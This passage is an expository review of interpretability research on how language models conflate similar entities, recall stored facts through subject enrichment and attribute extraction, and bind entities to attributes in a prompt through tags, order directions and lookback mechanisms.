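In at least one clear case, a shared first name led a model to the wrong person. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a little-known entrepreneur and photo artist, which the model completed with "Elon Musk".

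*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) follows this example from layer to layer. The example differs slightly from the others because the model had to produce the surname rather than read it. It therefore shows a pull towards a famous name, but not that the model would misread "Elon Ganor" if the prompt gave the full name.

### One entity stored as several

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat one entity as two. A well-known sign is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the model has two separate representations of Mary Stone. One forms in the lower layers when the model reads her name, and the other in the upper layers when it predicts her name as an answer. Ordinary training does little to make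 the two match.

Wang and Sun trained small transformers on invented facts and their reversals, then tested whether the models could reverse new facts. When each entity had a single vector and no name, models trained on 50,000 entities reached a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.95, where 1 means that the right answer always came first. When every entity instead had a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0%, however many layers the model had.

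Part of the ability returned when new models were trained to predict the internal vector they would form on reading a name, instead of the name's tokens. This training forces the two versions of the name to agree. The result supports the explanation, although the experiments used artificial names and small models.

The models did worse when more entities had similar names. In the main experiments, ten entities shared each first name or surname. When 20 did, the deeper models' scores dropped to nearly zero, even with the new training goal. Wang and Sun argue that similar names activate many of the same neurons, so learning something about one person also shifts the vectors of the others. If so, a model can treat one person as two people and, at the same time, confuse that person with someone who has a similar name.

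The way a text presents a fact can also split an entity. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, invented 15,000 people and wrote up the same facts about them as biographies and as questions with answers. They trained a model with 35 million parameters in three ways and tested how well it could complete the biographies:

- With biographies only, it got 83.8% right.
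- With both formats, but a separate set of tokens for each, it got 51.5% right. Sharing no tokens, the two formats were like two unrelated languages, and almost nothing learned in one was available in the other.
- With both formats and ordinary tokens, it got 18.8% right.

If the model had stored each person once, the second format should have needed little extra space. Instead, the two formats competed for space. The model got nearly 100% of the questions correct in every case that included them, and did worse on the other format. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to fill the model's capacity, so a larger model might not have this problem, but they cite research in which much larger models failed to recall a fact in one language when Wikipedia contains it only in another.

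### How much conflation starts with the name?

When a name gives the model little information, the most plausible cause of confusion is that the model failed to identify the entity. It can't tell two people called Michael Jordan apart without context, and it may form only a rough representation of a person with an obscure name.

In *Think Before You Link* (2026), a model had to match mentions of entities in several languages to Wikipedia pages with the help of a search tool. It was wrong for 31.1% of rare entities and 8.4% of the others. Some of the errors were mix-ups between similar names. For "Kinabalu" in an Indonesian text, the model chose the city of Kota Kinabalu instead of an electoral constituency called Kinabalu, although both were in the search results. But such mix-ups made up a smaller share of the errors for rare entities, where more of the answers were completely wrong.

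Failed identification explains fewer errors when the names are distinct and the people are fairly well known. Hu and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong scientist even though they had both relevant facts right when asked separately. In those cases, the model had presumably told the two names apart. It could still have confused them in the longer question, but the same full names appear in both the separate and longer questions, so it more likely failed to retrieve or compare the facts correctly. If so, failed identification could explain at most 20% to 64% of the errors on names-only questions, depending on the model, and some of those errors must come from facts the model never learned.

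A model that gives Slovakia the capital of Slovenia has probably identified the country correctly and made the mistake at a later stage. The two names look alike, but both are common in training text, and Morand and colleagues found that frequency matters most for how well a model represents a name.

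## How does a model recall a stored fact about an entity?

A language model given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" will normally continue with "German". The standard account of how it recalls this stored fact comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The account has three steps:

1. Early and middle layers add many of Merkel's attributes to the vector at the last token of her name. This is subject enrichment.
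2. Attention carries information about the *relation*, the kind of attribute that the prompt asks for, to the last position. Here the relation is "mother tongue" and the last position is "is".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the information at "is" to pick out the matching attribute from Merkel's vector. They add it to the vector at "is", and the model produces "German".

Enrichment adds far more information to the entity's vector than the prompt requires. The vector at "Merkel" might hold "chancellor", "Berlin" and "physics" alongside "German", and the model selects one of them only in the last step. A mix-up could therefore begin either when the model adds information to the vector or when it selects from it.

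### Evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 factual prompts that each model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to certain words over a range of layers, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does. The 60% is somewhat inflated because many prompts begin with the name, and blocking attention to the first token lowers the probability whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first token unblocked, the largest drop was 40%.

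To see what an enriched vector contains, they converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it came from the last layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted a token as an attribute if it wasn't a common word and appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the entity. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were attributes. For the average of the name's token vectors before any layer had processed them, the share was only about 4% in GPT-2. Switching off ten early MLPs in a row cut the share of attributes by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The MLPs therefore do most of the enrichment.

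This definition of an attribute is loose, as some of the examples show. For the hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens include the Oilers and the Canucks, two of his teams, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, for which he never played. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens include "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". An enriched vector can apparently contain attributes of related entities, although the study used only prompts that the models answered correctly.

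Geva and colleagues then looked for the point at which the model extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, the top token in the output of at least one of GPT-2's attention layers was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When attention extracted the answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's own vector, out of some 50,000 tokens. So the attention heads raise one attribute above hundreds of other tokens rather than simply copying the most prominent one, and some of those other tokens could easily be attributes of a similar entity.

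Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave the later attention layers an early version of the name's vector, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. It may not have fallen further partly because attention heads store some facts themselves. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions, the weights of at least one head linked a token in the name to the answer. One of these heads links "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". The head receives an enriched vector, which may help it distinguish a Swedish Sven from a Danish one. If it received only the first name, it would treat them alike.

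The Merkel prompt complicates the three steps slightly because "mother tongue" comes before "Merkel". The vector at "Merkel" can therefore also take up the relation, and enrichment might already favour her language. But Geva and colleagues checked both word orders and found that information about the entity moved to the last position in the same range of layers.

### Causal tracing

Earlier evidence for the role of the MLPs came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which works like this for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

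1. Run the model normally, so that it predicts "Seattle", and save its vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors for "The Space Needle". The model will probably lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector at one position and layer, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The size of the recovery is the *indirect effect* of the restored vector:

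$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the last token of the name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies an entity and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

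Researchers use causal tracing to find vectors that are enough to restore an answer, and they block attention to find the routes by which information travels. Both methods show that the last token of the name and the MLPs matter most, although Geva and colleagues found that enrichment begins in earlier layers than causal tracing had suggested.

Neither method gives much evidence about why models confuse similar entities. Noise stops the model from identifying the Space Needle but does not steer it towards any other landmark. Restoring a vector therefore shows that it carries enough information to recover "Seattle", but not how well it distinguishes the Space Needle from a similar building such as the CN Tower in Toronto.

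MLPs may not matter most in every model either. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. The results for GPT and Llama models matched earlier findings, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, restoring the output of early attention layers had more effect than restoring the MLPs. Cutting those attention layers out of the restored run made little difference, which is not entirely consistent with this result. However, another test, which set the output of several consecutive layers to zero, also suggested that early attention was important. Early attention heads combine the tokens of a name, so part of their effect in Qwen-based models may come from this step rather than from storing facts about the entity.

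### Reading an attribute with a linear formula

The last step of the standard account leaves open what calculation turns Merkel's vector into "German". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a simple formula comes close:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the intermediate-layer vector at the last token of the entity's name, and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument" or "has the capital", has its own matrix $W$ and constant $b$. To estimate $W$, the researchers measured how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, and averaged the result over eight examples. This method underestimates the size of the change, and the number $\beta$ corrects for that.

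They tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, by checking how often it gave the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, it matched the model for most entities. It failed on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

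The formula also works in reverse. To make the model say that the trumpeter Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers used $W$ to calculate how his vector had to change, then patched in the edited vector. For many relations, this worked about as well as replacing the whole vector with a guitarist's. The edit changes the vector in only some directions, so in principle a model could give Davis the wrong instrument without mistaking him for someone else.

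The same point follows from the formula. For two entities $A$ and $B$ and one relation, the constant cancels out:

$$o_A - o_B \approx \beta W (s_A - s_B)$$

The two answers differ only because $W$ picks up some of the difference between the vectors. Two vectors could differ a great deal overall and still produce nearly the same answer to one question if $W$ ignores the directions in which they differ. The overall similarity of two entities may therefore not predict well whether a model will mix up a particular fact about them.

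Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found similar extremes across relations in the newer open model OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. They also measured what an entity's vector makes the model ready to produce after a neutral prompt, "[X] is known for". The formula worked better for relations where the model's answers were more prominent in this readout, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. This suggests that the formula's success depends largely on how prominent enrichment has already made the attribute in the entity's vector.

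In the neutral readout, some entities' vectors also seemed to contain another entity's attributes. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For Rolf Thommessen, listed in the data as an actor, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. In both cases the surname seems to have outweighed the first name. These are single examples and the explanations are the researchers' own, but they suggest that the model can add the wrong entity's attributes during enrichment, before it has processed any question.

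A model can state the wrong attribute even when the right one is still readable from the vector at the entity's name. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the formula for capitals to the vector at the last "England", the true answer came first in 54% of cases. With an instruction to repeat the falsehood, the figures were 3% and 63%. The misleading prompts caused these errors, rather than confusion with a similar entity.

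### Adding up separate contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that several separate components each favour many possible answers, and that the model gives the correct one because all of them favour it. This selection is much less precise than in the standard account, which suggests that heads select only one attribute.

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a token's logit is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

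$$\text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_c u_t \cdot c$$

Each $c$ is the output of one attention head or MLP at the last position, and $u_t$ is the direction that the model uses to score token $t$. Each term can be thought of as a vote for or against the token. For attention heads, Chughtai and colleagues also separated the votes that came from the entity's name from those that came from the words expressing the relation. They found four kinds of component:

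- *Subject heads* attend to the name and vote for the entity's attributes, whatever the question. One of them votes strongly for "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- *Relation heads* attend to the relation and vote for many answers of the right kind. Asked for a country, they favour a whole range of countries, and the entity makes almost no difference to which ones.
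- *Mixed heads* attend to both and combine the two roles.
- The MLPs at the last position also vote for many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

For the Merkel prompt, subject heads might boost "Germany", "chancellor" and "German", while relation heads boost "French", "English" and "German". Only "German" gets a strong boost from both.

If the model works this way, wrong answers that fit either the entity or the relation should also score well, and they do. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top answer was "France", followed by "Belgium" and "Paris". For the university where Alan Turing was a professor, the model ranked Manchester first, Cambridge second and Edinburgh third.

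Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with one model, Pythia-2.8b, and 106 prompts. They included a prompt only if the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and the correct answer was usually the top prediction. They found the same types of attention head in GPT-2, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but they describe the boundaries between the types as somewhat arbitrary and don't estimate how much each type matters.

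Two studies from 2026 fit the additive picture. In one, Rohweder and colleagues tested what each part of the linear formula supplies by swapping parts between relations. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. When they put the entity's part ($\beta W s$) from the "largest city" formula into the "capital" formula, the result still gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as before the swap. The constant $b$ on its own gave none. So the constant mainly supplies the kind of answer and the entity's part supplies the country, and the two can be added even when they come from different formulas.

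*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied the recall of facts that change over time, using prompts with a date that determines the answer. In four open models, the date affected the answer by two routes. One passed through the vector at the end of the entity's name, and the other went directly to the last position. Both routes contributed on most prompts, and their effects added up.

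### How a related entity's attribute could win

Adding up votes makes recall robust, because no single component has to be right. It also suggests a way for one entity's attribute to replace another's. Suppose that the prompt is "The capital of Slovakia is", and that the votes look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Votes from the entity | Votes from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
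| Bratislava | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ljubljana | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Slovak | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| London | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Bratislava gets the most votes, and Ljubljana comes second because it is a capital and because Slovakia's vector, like Sukarno's, contains some of its neighbours' attributes. If the votes for Bratislava from Slovakia fell from 5 to 2, Bratislava's total would be 4 and Ljubljana would win. The model would not have mistaken Slovakia for Slovenia, because "Slovak" would still get more votes from Slovakia than any other candidate.

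More generally, write $S$ for the votes that come from the entity and $R$ for those that come from the relation. The wrong answer $w$ beats the correct answer $a$ when

$$R_w - R_a > S_a - S_w$$

The right side measures how much more the entity boosts its own attribute than the wrong answer. It will be small if the two entities have similar vectors or if the model has learned little about the entity it is asked about. The left side measures how much more the relation boosts the wrong answer than the correct one. Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads consistently boost some cities more than others, regardless of the country. If these heads boost a wrong answer, the model can output it with a smaller contribution from the entity.

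This explanation of conflation is an inference. There is some evidence for each factor, but showing that these factors cause mix-ups would require choosing pairs of similar entities in advance and measuring how strongly the model favors the other entity's attribute when it answers wrong.

The closest test is in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which examines wrong answers instead of right ones. They gave three open models about 80,000 factual prompts and divided the errors into two types. They called an error an *enrichment* failure if the correct answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the entity's name, and an *extraction* failure if it did but the model still gave another answer.

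| Model | Correct answers | Enrichment failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

In enrichment failures, the entities tended to be obscure and the wrong answers were often nonsensical. In extraction failures, the entity was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. The additive account would predict this pattern when subject heads promote the wrong attribute.

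But a wrong answer can be strongly associated with an entity without being a fact about a different one. A model might give the city where a politician worked instead of the one where she was born, and the study doesn't separate such errors from conflations. The 1% threshold is also loose, since for Llama 2 the correct answer only has to rank among the top 320 tokens, which it could do even if the model has stored the fact weakly. The share of extraction failures is therefore probably too high.

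### More than one path to the same fact

Even researchers who disagree about heads and votes mostly agree that the model first builds up the entity's vector and then reads from it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined how that vector develops from layer to layer. For each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, including the one about Merkel.

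Hochman and colleagues first tested how many layers a model needs to process a name well enough to recall a fact about it. They took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and fed them to every later layer, which they call locking. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need to process the name any further. On average, the earliest layer at which locking preserved the answer was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

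They then tested which of the layers up to that point were necessary. They ran a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and saved its vectors. In the Merkel run, they passed her vectors through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with Gates's vectors. If the answer is still "German", the model can do without the skipped layers, but if it becomes "English", they have skipped too many. In the paper's illustration, jumping straight from the input to layer 5 produces "English", while jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 produces "German". The search skips as many layers as it can at each step, and the layers that remain form a *computation path*.

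The average path used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. No single layer was normally enough, so a fact about Merkel is unlikely to be stored in one place. In 78.6% of Qwen's paths but only 33.1% of Llama's, the model could skip at least one layer along the way, so the "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better.

When the researchers allowed paths to end later, they found a different path that also gave the right answer in 80.1% of cases for Llama and 82.7% for Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other still gave the right answer.

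This doesn't prove that the models use these alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues point out that the later ones may play no part in an ordinary run and could be leftovers from training. Their endpoints also depend on the test. The alternative paths ended three or four layers later when the skipped layers received an earlier version of Merkel's own vector instead of Gates's. But the search tried only some combinations of layers, so it could have missed other paths.

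Another result conflicts more directly with the idea that the model fills one vector and then reads from it. The researchers gave the later layers the finished Merkel vectors from the end of the path, while the earlier layers held only Gates's. Llama then answered correctly in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the rest, the model must also have needed Merkel's vectors from earlier layers when processing the words after the name. The order of events in the standard account still holds, but recall seems to be spread over more layers than causal tracing suggested. This may be one reason the best layer for editing a fact is often not the one where tracing locates it.

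### Mixing up attributes without merging entities

Hochman and colleagues tested whether a model first works out that the prompt is about Angela Merkel and then looks up her language. They copied the vector at the end of the name, from each layer on the path in turn, into a different prompt that encourages the model to write out an entity's name and describe it. The model produced the full name for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths (the ones that end early) and 9.1% of Qwen's. So in most cases, the model could retrieve the attribute without passing through a state from which this method could read the person's identity.

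This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the method could miss some forms of the identity. Morand and colleagues recovered far more names from some models, but they did best with the middle layers, and the primary paths usually end before those. The low percentages therefore show only that the model can find Merkel's language without a complete, readable version of her name, not that her identity is absent.

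If a model doesn't answer every question about Merkel from a single record, it could get one of her attributes wrong and the others right. Hochman and colleagues found that different relations rely on somewhat different sets of layers, so a disturbance on the path to her mother tongue might not affect the path to her birthplace. The model could give another politician's mother tongue as hers but still name her office correctly. This is also an inference, since the study covered only correct answers. The alternative paths might even protect against such errors, if the model uses them.

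A mix-up might affect several attributes at once, though. Rohweder and colleagues could swap parts of the formulas for a country's capital and its largest city with little loss, so an error in one may often come with an error in the other. When a name points to the wrong person, as "Sobel" seems to have done, a whole group of that person's attributes can appear together.

These possibilities would produce different errors. If a model has merged two people, it should give one of them the other's birthplace, employer and prizes. If it has mixed up one attribute, the errors should be limited to that attribute and perhaps a few related ones. Hu and colleagues' results are evidence against complete merging for many pairs of scientists, because the models often gave the deciding fact correctly for both when asked about each separately.

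## How does a model link entities to attributes stated in the prompt?

In a prompt where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model can't answer questions about them from a list of the people and countries alone, because the list would be the same if they swapped countries. The number of possible one-to-one pairings grows quickly, from two for two people and two countries to 5,040 for seven objects and seven boxes. The model also can't reliably match each person to the nearest country in the text. In "Alice and Bob live in the capitals of France and Thailand respectively", the country nearest to Bob's name is France, where Alice lives.

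The model needs some internal way to mark which words belong together, including pairings that never occurred in training.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each entity and its attribute the same tag, which they call a *binding ID*. For Alice and Bob, it would work like this:

1. The model numbers the pairs in order. Alice and France get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand get tag 1.
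2. The vector at each name combines the entity $e$ with its tag $k$, written as a function $\Gamma_E(e, k)$.
3. The vector at each country combines the attribute $a$ with its tag in the same way, written $\Gamma_A(a, k)$.
4. When the question asks about Bob, the model finds Bob's tag and retrieves the attribute with the same tag.

The tag marks which attribute belongs to which entity but carries no information about either one. The second pair in a prompt would get tag 1, whatever it was about.

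Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. One is *factorizability*, meaning that each vector carries only its own content and tag. If so, replacing the vector at "France" with the vector at the first country in another prompt, say Peru, should make the model place Alice in Lima and still place Bob in Bangkok. The model's answers changed as predicted. When the researchers replaced the vectors for both Alice and her country, the model linked the new person to the new country. If they then asked about Alice, it had no clear preference for any answer.

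The other prediction is *position independence*, meaning that once the vectors have their tags, their positions in the prompt shouldn't matter. LLaMA models apply position information inside attention, at every layer, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Making Alice and Bob appear to trade places had almost no effect on the answers. Doing the same with the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they measure accuracy. That is reasonable for studying how binding works, but a model in ordinary use has no such correction, so the bias could cause some errors.

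"Position independence" is a slightly confusing name, because the tags reflect the order of the pairs. The model sets each tag when it processes the text, and moving the vector afterwards doesn't change the tag.

### Adding and subtracting tags

The simplest way for a vector to hold both content and a tag would be to add them together:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

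Here $f$ represents the content and $b$ the tag. If this is right, the content cancels out when we subtract the vector for a country in first place from the vector for the same country in second place:

$$\Gamma_A(a,1) - \Gamma_A(a,0) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 samples. Adding it to the vector at the first country and subtracting it from the vector at the second should exchange the countries' tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the people, then measured how often the model still gave the answers that the original prompt supports:

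| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on these particular directions.

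Models also seem to use the same tags for more than one kind of fact. In a version with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences taken from other tasks. Differences from sentences about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy and those from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The most important result for conflation is that a model can tell Alice from Bob and still mix up their cities if their tags are too similar. Removing the difference between two pairs' tags reduced the model to guessing. The pairs then received new tags, made by combining the old ones in various proportions. The model answered accurately again when the new tags were far apart, but its accuracy stayed near 50% when they were close together.

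Models don't use tags of this kind for every task. Feng and Steinhardt studied a multiple-choice task in which Tulu, an open model, had to match letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative". Tulu bound each letter directly to its option, and the vector at the end of the option contained the letter itself. Copying the vectors from the last two tokens of each option into another prompt was enough to switch the letters almost completely, although those tokens were identical in both prompts.

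### Order of appearance

If the tag depends only on a pair's place in the sequence, the model's vectors should contain some measure of order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for this measure in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, using prompts that place seven objects in seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Each prompt ended with a question about what one of the boxes contains.

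Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction clearly tracked the boxes' order in the list, with vectors for the first boxes at one end and those for the last boxes at the other. They found the same pattern in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

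Shifting a vector along this direction changed the model's answer. In one prompt, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about Box Z, which held the coffee. Moving the vector at "Z" by one step made the model answer "stone", and two steps made it answer "map". Three steps gave "map" again and four gave "string", skipping "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within one range or skips the next.

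The vectors' values along this direction rise from the beginning of the list to the end, which could mean that the direction only tracks how many tokens came before. To test this, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moves every word in the list to a later position but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The values correlated strongly with the order of the boxes but hardly at all with the amount of filler.

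The direction also tracked order in prompts that required no binding, where the text mentioned objects and boxes scattered about without placing any object in a box. The order of the objects and the order of the boxes still lined up nearly as well as before. The direction therefore seems to record order in general, which the model then uses for binding when the text says that two things go together. But Dai and colleagues examined only the vectors in the question, so their results don't explain how the model assigns an order to the words in the list.

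A single number per pair is also not enough when the prompt states several facts about each person. The same three researchers studied this case in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), using short texts about people such as Sean, who comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the cities formed a rough grid, ordered by person along one direction and by relation along the other. Berlin, for example, sat at the second person and the second relation. Disturbing the vectors along these two directions made the models less accurate, while equally large disturbances in random directions had little or no effect.

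The grid suggests two mistakes a model could make about where Jose lives. It could confuse Jose with Sean and answer Perm, which is an error along the direction for people. Or it could pick the right person but the wrong relation and answer Austin, which is an error along the direction for relations.

### From the question to the answer

Tags and order explain how a model could mark which words belong together, but some part of the network still has to use them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the process in the original Llama 7B, again with seven objects in seven boxes. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Working backwards from the answer, they identified 72 attention heads in four groups:

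1. Five *structure readers* work at the place in the list where the prompt mentions the box. They gather information about that clause.
2. Twenty *position detectors* work at the box's letter in the question. They take in this information and identify which clause the question is about.
3. Seven *position transmitters* carry the clause's position to the last token of the prompt.
4. Forty *value fetchers* use the position to attend to the right object and copy it into the answer.

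When the researchers kept these 72 heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%, and keeping random sets of 72 heads instead gave about zero.

Patching shows that the middle groups carry a position, rather than the box's letter or the object itself. Suppose the right answer to the current prompt is the first object, and we replace a head's output with its output from another prompt, which has different boxes and objects and whose right answer is the third object. If the head carries the object, the model would name the third object in the other prompt, but if it carries the position, the model would name the third object in the current prompt, which is the wrong answer to both. Patching most of the position detectors and transmitters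 made the model name the third object in the current prompt.

Position was only part of the explanation, though. In follow-up tests, the researchers patched the transmitters from prompts with a slightly different structure. Random text before the list made little difference, and the model gave the object predicted by position 35% of the time. That figure was 25% with an extra box at the start of the list, and 18% when the other prompt stated that the object was *not* in the box. The heads apparently count pairs rather than words, as Dai and colleagues would predict, but they also respond to what the text says about each pair. The prediction failed more often than it succeeded even in the best case, but patching only a few heads may understate how much the whole model relies on position.

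The study also gives some evidence about why the model made mistakes. Training the model further on arithmetic raised its accuracy on the boxes from 66% to 82%, although the arithmetic had nothing to do with boxes. The same heads were mainly responsible for its answers before and after. Copying the value fetchers' output from the improved model into the original brought the original up to the same level, as expected, since those heads carry the answer. Copying the position transmitters' output also helped considerably, which is more informative because it suggests that some of the original model's errors came from a weak signal about which clause to attend to.

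*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) described the steps in more detail in a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills his with beer, then Carla fills hers with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

The model answers with an operation that the researchers call a *lookback*. It copies one piece of identifying information to two places. One copy, the *address*, is stored beside the information that the model may need later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the place where the model needs the answer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings back the payload. For Carla's coffee, this happens twice:

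1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the characters and containers hold their places in the order. Carla and her container are both second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of those two places, which serve as the address. It also holds the place of "coffee" among the drinks, which is the payload.
3. The last token of the prompt receives the places of the character and container in the question. Attention matches them with the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink".
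4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds "second drink" as a pointer, but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention follows this pointer and retrieves the word.

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from another story in which Carla comes first and has tea. The researchers patched the last token's vector from that story into the original. When they patched a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already contained the word. When they patched a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer". We should expect that answer if the vector means "first drink" at that stage, even though neither story supports it.

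Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B showed similar patterns. The model had answered all 80 stories correctly, so the study explains correct answers rather than errors. But the steps suggest that a model could identify Carla correctly and still answer "beer" because it got the position in the order wrong.

A prompt can also change a pairing partway through, for example by moving the coffee to another box. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that pass on the updated binding and use it to answer a later question. The two families carry the information somewhat differently, so the details of one model's circuit may not apply to another.

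### How binding emerges in training

Language models learn to use tags and lookbacks during training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs and tracked how a similar ability developed. Each program assigns values to letters, as in "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and its last line asks for the value of one letter. To find the value of $z$, the model has to trace it through $q$ and $b$ to 8 while ignoring other chains of assignments.

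The model learned this in three phases. It first learned only to answer with a number, and about 12% of its answers were right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to give the number on the first line or sometimes the second, which works fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

The model kept the shortcut after learning the general method. Patching showed that when the answer was on the first line, the fully trained model often still sent the number straight to the end of the prompt in an early layer. On other programs, the general method overrode the shortcut. A preference for early items could therefore persist in a model that has also learned to bind properly, and might reappear whenever the general method gives a weak signal.

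This model apparently learned to look up a value by its name rather than relying on order alone. Wu and colleagues found that the vector at the end of an assignment contained both the letter's name and the number. Swapping only the part that held the name changed the answer as predicted 87% of the time. Although the model was small and trained on one task, the result shows that a transformer can learn to bind by content.

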